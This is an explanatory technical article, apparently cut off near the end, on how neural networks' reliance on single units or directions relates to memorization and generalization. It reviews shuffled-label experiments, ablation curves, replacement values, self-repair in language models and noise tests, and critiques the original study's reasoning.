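# Reliance on single directions in neural networks and its link to generalization

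## Background: hidden units, memorization and two regularizers

A single direction in a neural network is the activity of one hidden unit, or of one fixed weighted sum of hidden units. A trained network relies on single directions to the extent that silencing or disturbing them lowers its performance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, reported that networks that memorize their training data rely on single directions more than networks that generalize to new data. Their work at the AI laboratory DeepMind connected two previously separate lines of research, one on why very large networks generalize at all and the other on single units whose activity has an obvious meaning.

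### Units, activation space and directions

A feedforward network passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each of ten classes. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers and are made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Most of the networks discussed here use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights by stochastic gradient descent, which measures the error on a small random batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

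In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every number from the layer below. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides a small filter across the picture and records the filter's response at each position. These responses form a grid called a feature map. Because they all come from the same filter, Morcos and colleagues treat the whole map as one unit.

In a layer with two units, each input produces two activations, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. This plane is the layer's activation space, and each unit supplies one axis. Suppose two photographs of cats land at (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two photographs of dogs land at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first unit alone cannot separate the animals, because its values are 3 and 1 for the cats and 2 and 0 for the dogs, so no cut-off puts both cats on one side and both dogs on the other. The same is true of the second unit.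 However, the sum of the two activations is 4 for both cats and 2 for both dogs. This sum measures how far a point lies along the diagonal of the plane, which is a direction just as each axis is. The difference between the two activations corresponds to the other diagonal and carries no information about the animal, because it is 2 for one cat and one dog and −2 for the other cat and the other dog.

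A real layer has hundreds or thousands of units, and its activation space has one axis for each. A direction is any line through that space. A line along an axis corresponds to a single unit, and any other line corresponds to a linear combination of units. The next layer can easily use these combinations because its units compute weighted sums. The axes are still not arbitrary, because ReLU acts on each unit separately.

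### Generalization and the shuffled-label experiment

Researchers split their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to fit the weights, and a test set, which they hold back. Training accuracy and test accuracy are the shares of each set that the network classifies correctly. A network generalizes well if it does nearly as well on the test set as on the training set. The generalization error is the gap between its error rates on the two sets. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the test error only estimates the error over everything the network might encounter, so the measured gap is also an estimate.

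Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes, such as birds. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Networks for these tasks often have far more adjustable weights than training examples. In classical statistics, this raises the concern that a model might fit accidents of the training set that do not recur elsewhere. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how freely networks can fit their training data by removing the relationship between images and labels. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings used for the true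 labels. One image of a frog might be labeled "truck" and another "ship". The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could in principle fit them, but only by memorizing each image's label separately.

The networks did fit them. The figures below come from runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (randomly cropped or altered copies of the training images). The two multilayer perceptrons are fully connected networks, and the other two networks are convolutional.

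| Network on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

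Guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing that carries over to new images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11 percent, about what guessing gives with 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. Convolutional networks also fitted the training data when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise.

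If the labels are random, the label of one image cannot be inferred from the labels of the other 49,999, so a network that gets it right must have stored something specific to that image. In this sense, a network trained on shuffled labels is a memorizing network. A network with perfect training accuracy on true labels may also have memorized some images. The small Inception network got every training image right but about one test image in seven wrong, which suggests that it had fitted some of its training images in ways that do not work on new images.

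Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of random labels. They replaced each label, with probability *p*, by a class drawn at random, and trained networks at many values of *p* between 0 and 1. The networks fitted the whole training set every time, while test error rose steadily towards 90 percent. At intermediate values of *p*, therefore, a single network learns the regularity that remains and memorizes the exceptions. Morcos and colleagues adapted the method by shuffling a chosen fraction of the existing labels among the images, which broke the match between image and label but kept the number of labels in each class the same.

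Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any desired outputs on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line and gives each one its own ReLU unit, which switches on just before that example's position. One can then set the units' outgoing weights in order along the line, choosing each to make the output correct for that unit's example. Deleting a unit would generally spoil the output for every example further along. The proof shows only that such a solution exists, and gradient descent may not find anything like it. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the construction requires about 102,000 weights, and the smallest network in the table has 1.2 million.

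The result was awkward for learning theory because the usual explanations of generalization concern the family of functions that an architecture can express. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the best function in a family *H* can match random signs attached to the data:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

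Each σ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A low value guarantees a small gap between training and test error. But networks that fit random labels perfectly must have a value near 1, the maximum, where the guarantee places no useful limit on the gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* makes the same argument in reverse. If these networks were a simple family, the gap would be small, and since random labels make the test error high, the training error would be high too. But the training error is close to zero, so the family cannot be simple.

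The networks that generalized and those that memorized had the same architecture, size and training algorithm, so the difference between them must be a property of the particular weights that training arrived at. Zhang and colleagues left open what that property is, and Morcos and colleagues proposed reliance on single directions.

### Dropout and batch normalization

A regularizer is anything added to training to improve performance on new data, though it usually worsens the fit to the training data. Two are relevant here, one designed to regularize and one that does so as a side effect.

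Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, where every hidden unit has a one-half probability of outputting zero each time a training example is presented. After training, all units stay on, and their outgoing weights are scaled down so that the next layer receives the same total input on average as it did during training. The aim was to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units, since such combinations tend to fit the training set and fail elsewhere. On MNIST, 50 percent dropout together with a cap on the size of each unit's weights cut the number of test errors from 160, the best published result for a standard feedforward network, to about 130. In the fuller account by Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues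 (2014), *Dropout*, the letter *p* stands for the probability of keeping a unit, whereas the "dropout fraction" of Morcos and colleagues is the share of units removed, so a *p* of 0.8 corresponds to a dropout fraction of 0.2.

Batch normalization rescales each unit's values using statistics from the current mini-batch, the handful of examples on which the algorithm computes one training step. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed it mainly to speed up training. For each unit the procedure takes the values *x* across the batch, subtracts their mean μ, and divides by their standard deviation (with a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero). It then multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β, both of which the network learns along with its weights:

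$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

If a unit has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four images, the first step turns them into roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The second step lets training give them any other scale and centre, including the original ones, if that lowers the error. Ioffe and Szegedy apply both steps to the weighted sum, before the nonlinear function. In a convolutional layer, a whole feature map shares one mean, one variance, one γ and one β, so the operation works on units in the same sense as above. During training, the output for an image depends on the other images in its batch, and Ioffe and Szegedy found that this variation helped generalization enough for them to weaken dropout or leave it out. After training, fixed averages over the training data replace the batch statistics, which removes this dependence.

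Neither technique explains generalization by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed batch normalization from the small Inception network, test accuracy on the true labels fell modestly, from 85.75 to 82.00 percent. With both dropout and weight decay, the large Inception network still reached 91.18 percent training accuracy on random ImageNet labels. Regularizers affect whether a network learns a rule or memorizes examples, but a large network can still do either with them in place.

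### Single units with a recognizable meaning

The other line of research began in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex showed cells that respond to edges at particular places. Later work found cells tuned to individual objects or people, the "Jennifer Aniston neurons" mentioned by Morcos and Barrett (2018) in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. Looking for the stimulus that a cell prefers became the standard way to study it. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, trace how this approach passed to artificial networks. They attribute the focus on clearly tuned cells partly to technical limits on recording neural activity. They also cite later studies which found that such cells were fairly uncommon and that cells with no clear preference carried a good deal of information about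 the task, especially as a group.

Individual units in artificial networks soon became well known too. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. They then tested each unit at 20 cut-offs to find the one that best separated 13,026 photographs of faces from some 24,000 other images. The best unit classified 81.7 percent of the images correctly, compared with 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". The network also responded to cat faces and human bodies.

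Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model to predict the next byte (roughly one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A simple cut-off on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held nearly all the model's information about sentiment.

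The comparison shows only that one unit is enough to read off the sentiment. The other 4,095 units together might have worked almost as well, but nobody had tested them without it. In a second experiment, Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews, and the text came out mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable to match. The unit therefore influences the output when forced to an extreme value, but the model may still not need it, because other units could carry the same information. Testing whether the model needs it means removing the unit's information and measuring how much worse the model performs at its task.

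Morcos and colleagues observed that no earlier study of selective units had tested whether a unit's tuning to a class was related to how much the network needed that unit. In an image classifier, they could measure this need by silencing each unit in turn, which takes one line of code. They used this test to ask whether networks that memorize depend more on single directions than networks that generalize, whether dropout and batch normalization change that dependence, and whether a unit that responds mainly to one class matters more to the network than a unit with no clear preference.

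## How reliance on single directions is measured

Silencing units one at a time gives a score for each unit. To score a whole network, Morcos and colleagues silenced more and more units together and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. The test is easy to run, but the result depends on the order in which units are silenced and on the value that replaces a silenced unit's activation.

### The cumulative ablation curve

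The test uses a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The experimenter puts the units in a random order, clamps the first few so that they output zero for every image, and measures the network's accuracy on all the images. The experimenter then clamps the next few units as well, measures accuracy again, and continues until every unit is clamped. A plot of accuracy against the fraction of units clamped is called the cumulative ablation curve. One random order might remove several important units early by chance, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten orders.

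Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on shuffled labels is already at chance on test images. Their curves therefore start near 1. They end at chance because, when every unit in a layer outputs zero, the layers above receive the same numbers for every image and the network puts every image in the same class. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest scores, so chance is 0.005.

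The ablation experiments removed units from all hidden layers of the fully connected networks, but removed feature maps from only the last three layers of the convolutional networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, those three layers contain 1,536 of the 2,816 feature maps. The convolutional curves therefore measure reliance on units late in the network, even though single ablations did more damage in early layers.

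To compare many networks, it helps to reduce each curve to one number. If *a*(*f*) is the accuracy with a fraction *f* of the units clamped, averaged over the random orders, the ablation AUC is the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 a(f)\,df$$

A low AUC means high reliance. Take two networks with ten classes. Network A keeps an accuracy of 1.0 until half its units are gone and then falls in a straight line to 0.1. Network B falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 30 percent of its units and stays there. Their areas are:

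$$\text{A: } 0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times \frac{1.0 + 0.1}{2} = 0.775$$

$$\text{B: } 0.3 \times \frac{1.0 + 0.1}{2} + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.235$$

The lowest plausible value here is 0.1, for a network that drops to chance as soon as it loses any units. Subtracting chance and dividing by 0.9 would put network A at 0.75 and network B at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this correction, areas from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable. The score also depends on the range of the curve. If the experimenter stopped at 80 percent of the units and divided the area by 0.8, network A would score about 0.90 and network B about 0.27.

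The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. If a network's accuracy falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.1 as units are removed, its AUC is 0.55, and losing the first tenth of its units lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points. A network whose accuracy stays at 1.0 until half its units are gone and then drops immediately to 0.1 has the same AUC, but losing the first tenth has no effect on its accuracy.

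### Single units, random sets and targeted sets

A unit's importance is how much performance drops when only that unit is removed. The ablation AUC measures reliance when units are removed at random. Experimenters can also measure reliance under targeted removal, where they remove units in an order chosen to do as much damage as possible. The three measures can give sharply different results, even within one network.

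Ablating units one at a time can miss information that the network needs if more than one unit carries it. Suppose that two units each have an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and that the network outputs "cat" whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit lowers the sum for cats from 2 to 1 and leaves it at 0 for dogs, so every answer stays correct and each unit has a measured importance of zero. Removing both makes the sum 0 for every image, so the network labels every cat a dog. If half the images show cats, its accuracy falls to 50 percent.

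The result of an ablation also depends on the layer above. If the cut-off were 1.5 instead of 0.5, removing either copy would make the network label every cat as a dog, even though the remaining copy still carries all the information. An ablation measures how well the rest of the network performs with what remains, and that performance can be poor even when no essential information is missing.

Randomly removing larger sets of units does eventually remove both copies. When half of a large layer is gone, both are missing in about one case in four. With three copies, all would be missing in about one case in eight. In general, if a fraction *f* of the units is removed, the chance of losing all *k* copies is about *f* to the power *k*. Copies therefore keep the curve high until more units are removed, and dropout can lead a network to form them.

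Targeted removal needs a way to rank the units. Barrett and colleagues describe a simple method from research on pruning, the practice of removing parts of a network to make it smaller. It ranks feature maps by the sum of the absolute values of their weights, which is one of the best signals of their importance. A greedy search takes more computation. It tries removing each remaining unit, permanently removes the one whose absence harms performance most, and repeats. Finding the first 23 units to remove from a layer of 256 takes about 5,600 evaluations of the network. The search can still overlook a pair of duplicate units, because removing either one alone has no effect.

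*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared several orders of removing units from the same networks. (Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.) The researchers trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. Some networks had standard training. For others, the researchers rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every unit in the first hidden layer, which spread the computation over almost all 256 units. The areas below are areas under the curve of test accuracy against the fraction of that layer removed, from 0 to 0.8.

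| Order of removal | Result | Standard training | Equalized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Area | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights first | Area | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Greedy, most damaging unit first | Units removed before accuracy falls below 0.5 | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Area | 0.949 | 0.718 |

The standard networks had slightly higher test accuracy before ablation, 0.998 against 0.976 for the equalized networks. Their accuracy depended mostly on a small number of units, and many of the others had almost no outgoing weight and could be removed without harm. The standard networks therefore look more reliant on single units than the equalized networks when units are removed at random or the most damaging are removed first, and less reliant when the units with the smallest outgoing weights are removed first. A claim that one network is more robust to ablation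 than another is incomplete without the order of removal. The ablation AUC of Morcos and colleagues averages over random orders, so a network can have a high value and still contain a small set of units whose removal would ruin its performance.

### The value that replaces a unit

Morcos and colleagues ablated a unit by clamping its output to a fixed value, so that it no longer depended on the input. They noted that a value the unit rarely takes might itself cause damage. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they compared clamping to zero with clamping to the feature map's mean over the training set, calculated separately for each position in the map. Clamping to the mean was significantly more damaging, so they used zero in all their other ablations.

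Clamping units to zero does less harm than clamping them to their means, which is surprising because the mean seems like the best guess for a missing value. This is possibly because many ReLU units are off most of the time. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for 90 images out of 100 and 10 for the other ten. Clamping it to zero gives the right value for 90 images, while clamping it to its mean of 1 gives the right value for none. When hundreds of units are clamped to their means, the next layer receives a combination of small activations that no real image would produce.

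Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts wrong information, either because the replacement value fits some other input or because it conflicts with what the remaining units carry. In their example, a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels depends entirely on one component. If the component's information disappeared, the sensible output would be a probability of 0.5 for each label, and the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label) would be about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value that belongs to the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

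To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here *M*(*X*) is the intact model's output for input *X*, and *M_A*(*X*, *a*) is its output with component *A* held at *a*. The loss function measures how far apart the two outputs are. On average, no replacement that ignores the input can do better than the constant that minimizes the expected loss. This includes random replacements, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the expected losses of constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The mean is the best constant in the special case where the loss is squared distance and the output depends linearly on the component, with a slope unrelated to the component's own value. Networks with ReLU units are not linear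 in this way.

Li and Janson compared replacement values in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0 percent as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the apparent damage from zeroing therefore came from spoofing. Zeroing typically did more damage than using the mean in this model, the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues found in image classifiers. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of units, for which an output of zero does not mean "off" as it does for a single ReLU unit.

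The same argument about averages applies to accuracy, so the fall in a curve made by clamping units to zero is an upper limit on the fall due to missing information alone. The gap between the two may differ from one network to another, so some of the difference between two curves could arise because the zeros disrupt one network more, apart from the information lost. Clamping to the best constants would reduce this problem, but the best constants depend on which other units are missing, so the experimenter would have to refit them at every point on every curve.

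### Compensation by later layers

An ablation measures the output after all later layers have processed the damage. In language models, these layers often offset much of the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. In models of this type, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. The direct effect of a layer is what its output adds to the logit of the top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than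 the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since the later layers also lose an input that they normally use.

When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, which carries information between positions in the text, a later attention layer increased its own contribution. Some of the last layers, which normally lower the top answer's score (its logit), lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model had trained without dropout, so training with missing units does not explain the effect. McGrath and colleagues argue that in ablation studies, including earlier ones such as Morcos and colleagues', a small total effect does not show that a component is unimportant. They add that important components may even be the most likely to withstand ablation.

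In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without the head. Possibly 30 percent of the repair came from a final normalization step that divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. For one head in a small model, on the words where it contributed most, the total shrank 90.66 percent of the time when the head's output was replaced with a value from other text, 98.75 percent of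 the time with the mean, and always with zero. The choice of replacement value therefore affects the amount of repair. Batch normalization cannot compensate this way after training, because it then uses fixed averages.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes one: when a unit's signal is weakened, parts of the model that were already opposing it oppose it less. Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a twin that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these units' activations in steps from the value for the statement towards the value for its twin, rather than deleting the units. If other units switched on to replace a lost signal, their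 contributions should have stayed flat at first and then risen. Instead, the contributions changed roughly in a straight line. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the main units. These 52 already opposed the verdict in the intact model, and their opposition shrank as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the share that opposes the main signal may differ elsewhere.

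These experiments give another reason, besides duplicated units, to distrust a low score from a single ablation, although they do not establish that the image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues compensate for removed units. Cumulative removal is less prone to this problem because it eventually removes the compensating units too.

### Noise in all units at once

Clamping units tests only the directions along the axes of activation space, so a network might keep its accuracy under clamping and still depend heavily on a particular combination of units. To test other directions, Morcos and colleagues added zero-mean Gaussian noise to every unit at once and raised its variance step by step. They scaled the noise to each unit's variance over the training set, so units whose activations varied more received more noise. They present this as a test of reliance on random single directions.

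The noise pushes each image's point in activation space along a different random line. The resulting accuracy reflects all of these displacements together, so it does not measure how much the network relies on any one direction.

Removing a direction is a different operation, called projection. In the two-unit layer from the background section, cats are at (3, 1) and (1, 3) and dogs are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Projecting out the diagonal that corresponds to the sum moves the cats to (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the dogs to the same two points, so cats and dogs can no longer be told apart. Projecting out the other diagonal, which corresponds to the difference, puts both cats at (2, 2) and both dogs at (1, 1), so they can still be told apart. Noise in both units disturbs both the useful sum and the useless difference.

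The two operations also differ greatly in size. Let σ*ᵢ* be the standard deviation of unit *i* in a layer of *n* units. Projecting out one random direction, while keeping its mean value, moves a point by an average squared distance of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2$$

Adding noise with *s* times each unit's standard deviation moves a layer's activations by an expected squared distance of *s*² times the sum of the units' variances. In a layer of 512 units, this equals the expected squared distance from projecting out one random direction when *s* is about 0.044. At *s* = 1, it is 512 times as large. Projecting out a single random direction from a layer this wide would probably change very little in most networks. A closer counterpart to cumulative ablation would be to project out more and more random directions and plot accuracy against their number.

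Noise also leaves some of the original information in place, so Li and Janson class it as only a partial ablation. In one of their experiments, GPT-2-XL gave the correct answer to factual prompts a probability of 30.6 percent. Adding noise with three times the natural standard deviation to the numbers that represent the subject of the sentence reduced this to 12.3 percent. Replacing those numbers with a fitted constant reduced it to 8.7 percent, so some information about the subject had survived even very strong noise. Having several units carry the same signal also makes a network less sensitive to noise, because independent noise partly cancels when the next layer adds the units up.

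The noise test is still a useful check on the ablation curves. If one network tolerates less noise than another, its greater fragility extends beyond the loss of individual units. But the test cannot distinguish a network that depends on a few directions from one that is slightly sensitive to noise in every direction.

### Reliance and flat minima

Researchers have also tried to explain generalization by the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, which is flat if the loss hardly rises when the weights shift a little and sharp if it rises steeply. Morcos and colleagues cite several studies arguing that flat minima generalize better, and later work showing that sharp minima can generalize well too. They consider their own results consistent with the studies favoring flat minima, since they expect a network at a flat minimum to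 be insensitive to disturbance along single directions.

Reliance on single directions is related to the flatness of the loss around a minimum. Sager and colleagues deleted units by setting all their outgoing weights to zero, which changes the output in exactly the same way as clamping the units to zero. But this is a large change to a few weights, while flatness concerns small changes to any of the weights. A loss that is flat near the minimum can still rise steeply further away.

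The sharpness of a minimum can also change without any change in reliance on single directions. Suppose a ReLU unit has an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, so that it contributes 1 to the next layer. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 100 raises the activation to 100, and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 brings the contribution back to 1. The network still computes the same function and generalizes equally well. Reliance on the unit is also unchanged, because clamping it to zero does the same damage as before, and so does noise scaled to its variance. However, adding 0.01 to the outgoing weight now raises the contribution from 1 to 2, where before it raised it only to 1.01, so the minimum is far sharper in that weight.

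Rankings by outgoing weight have a related weakness, because this rescaling would move the unit towards the end of the removal order without changing what it does. To check whether scale had affected their results, Sager and colleagues also multiplied each unit's outgoing weights by its average activation, which cancels the effect of rescaling. The computation was still much more evenly spread in the equalized networks (0.81) than in the standard ones (0.34), where 1 means perfectly even.

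## Networks that memorize compared with networks that generalize

Morcos and colleagues first shuffled labels to control how much networks memorized. They then compared 200 networks trained on true labels. In both experiments, the networks that generalized worse lost accuracy faster as the researchers removed units. The evidence for this pattern is stronger than the evidence for their explanation of it.

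### Ablation after training on shuffled labels

For each of three datasets, Morcos and colleagues trained several copies of one network. They trained one copy on the true labels and shuffled a different fraction of the labels for each of the others.

| Dataset | Network | Length of training | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 512 units | 640 passes through the data | All hidden units |
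| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, 11 layers | 100 passes through the data | Feature maps in the last three layers |
| ImageNet | Residual, 50 layers | 200,000 training steps | Feature maps in the last three layers |

A residual network is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Both convolutional networks used batch normalization. For ImageNet with shuffled labels, Morcos and colleagues left out data augmentation, because adding altered copies of the photographs would have greatly enlarged the training set and prevented memorization. The comparison with true labels is cleanest if the network trained on true labels also went without augmentation.

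On all three datasets, accuracy fell significantly faster as units were removed in the networks trained on shuffled labels, but a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall. The error bars on these curves show variation across ten random orders of removal, not across separately trained networks, so chance differences between training runs could have put some neighbouring curves out of order. The experiment is good evidence that shuffling labels increases reliance on single units, but weaker evidence that reliance rises steadily with the amount a network memorizes.

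Two networks with the same training accuracy can classify their training images by different margins. The margin is the gap between the score for the right class and the highest score for any other class. For example, one network might give an image a score of 9 for the right class and 2 for the runner-up, while another gives it 5 and 4. Removing a unit that adds 2 to the right class's score leaves the first network's answer unchanged but makes the second network misclassify the image. Zhang and colleagues had found that random labels take longer to fit. A network that fits its labels late in a training run of fixed length has less time to widen its margins. Narrow margins could therefore explain part of the difference between the curves, even if both networks used the same number of units in much the same way.

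### Noise in all units

The contrast might have been specific to clamping whole units at zero, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with their noise test. Over ten runs, the networks trained on shuffled labels were again substantially more sensitive, and this time the difference was consistent.

This rules out the possibility that memorizing networks are fragile only along the axes of activation space, or only when units are set to zero. It does not rule out narrow margins as an explanation, because they would make a network less tolerant of any disturbance, whether noise or ablation.

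### Two hundred networks trained on true labels

Shuffled labels force a network to memorize. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels to test whether reliance on single directions also varies among networks that could have learned the same rule. The networks had the same architecture but differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

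The five networks with the lowest generalization error kept their accuracy through more ablation than the five with the highest. Morcos and colleagues also plotted the ablation AUC of all 200 networks against their generalization error. The points fell into separate clusters rather than a continuous band, and reliance on single units changed abruptly between clusters. They suggested that the training procedure might have produced only a few types of solution. They also noted that AUC and generalization error were negatively correlated within clusters, so even in the cluster with high AUC and low error, networks that relied less on single units tended to generalize better.

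Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate to obtain networks that generalized to different degrees. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the learning rate may affect generalization and reliance separately. Suppose that 100 networks trained with a low rate all have generalization errors near 0.35 and AUCs near 0.4, while 100 trained with a high rate have errors near 0.20 and AUCs near 0.7. Across all 200 networks the correlation would be strong, even if error and AUC were unrelated among networks trained with the same rate. Comparing the five networks that generalized best with the five that generalized worst would not solve this problem, since the two groups would probably come from different learning rates.

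The correlation within clusters is some evidence against this explanation, but a cluster could contain several learning rates. A cleaner test would compare networks that share a learning rate and differ only in starting weights and image order. The area under a curve (AUC) also depends on the curve's starting height, so the comparison is fair only among networks that fit the training set about equally well. Even with the confound, the AUC might be useful for choosing among training settings, but it would then reflect the setting and not a direct link between reliance and generalization.

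### The description-length argument

Morcos and colleagues offered what they called a rough intuition for why memorization should increase reliance. They imagined two networks trained on the same data, one that memorizes each label and one that finds the underlying structure. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The shortest possible description of the memorizing network is longer than that of the structure-finding network.
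2. The memorizing network therefore uses more of its capacity.
3. It therefore uses more single directions.
4. A disturbance along a random direction is therefore more likely to interfere with what the memorizing network represents.

A footnote adds the assumption that the memorizing network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity.

The claim about description length is sound for shuffled labels. Anyone who has the CIFAR-10 images and a network that fits them can recover all 50,000 labels by running the network. If the labels are random, the network must therefore contain at least as much information as the labels:

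$$50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

A rule need not grow this way as the number of images increases. Morcos and colleagues also cite Achille and Soatto, who found in 2017 that networks trained on random labels store more information in their weights. The same calculation implies that this information should increase with the fraction of shuffled labels. With half the labels shuffled, a network that already had a perfect rule for the true labels would still need about 121,000 bits to store the exceptions. But if reliance on single directions simply rose with description length, the ablation curves would be in order of label corruption, which was not always the case.

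The calculation is also less relevant to the 200 networks trained on true labels, because they all learned from the same labels. The argument applies to them only if the networks that generalized worse also memorized more of their training images, which is plausible but can't be inferred from the labels.

It is less clear that a longer description means the network uses more of its capacity. The convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 network contain about 7.8 million weights, so the 166,000 bits needed for the random labels are roughly one bit for every 47 weights. In principle the network could store all the labels in a small part of itself, which is why the assumption in the footnote matters. The shortest description is also only a minimum, and gradient descent doesn't force a network to carry out a simple rule with few units. The two groups of networks trained by Sager and colleagues learned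 the same arithmetic rule, but one group relied mostly on a small set of units and the other used nearly the whole layer.

The step from capacity to directions has a clear counterexample in a network whose solution researchers can write down. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. Each network had one hidden layer of 500 units, and in the main experiments each unit squared its summed input instead of applying ReLU. In the known solution, a unit's weights rise and fall as a cosine wave across the 97 numbers, and different units have waves of different frequencies. For inputs *m* and *n*, the score for each possible answer *q* is approximately

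$$\text{score}(q) \approx \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} \cos\frac{2\pi\,\omega_i\,(m+n-q)}{97}$$

Here *ωᵢ* is the frequency of unit *i*. Every cosine equals 1 when *q* is the right answer, so the score is 1, but the cosines for a wrong answer have different signs and nearly cancel. Removing a random half of the units lowers the right answer's score to about 0.5, while the wrong answers' scores stay close to zero in a wide layer. The network therefore still answers correctly.

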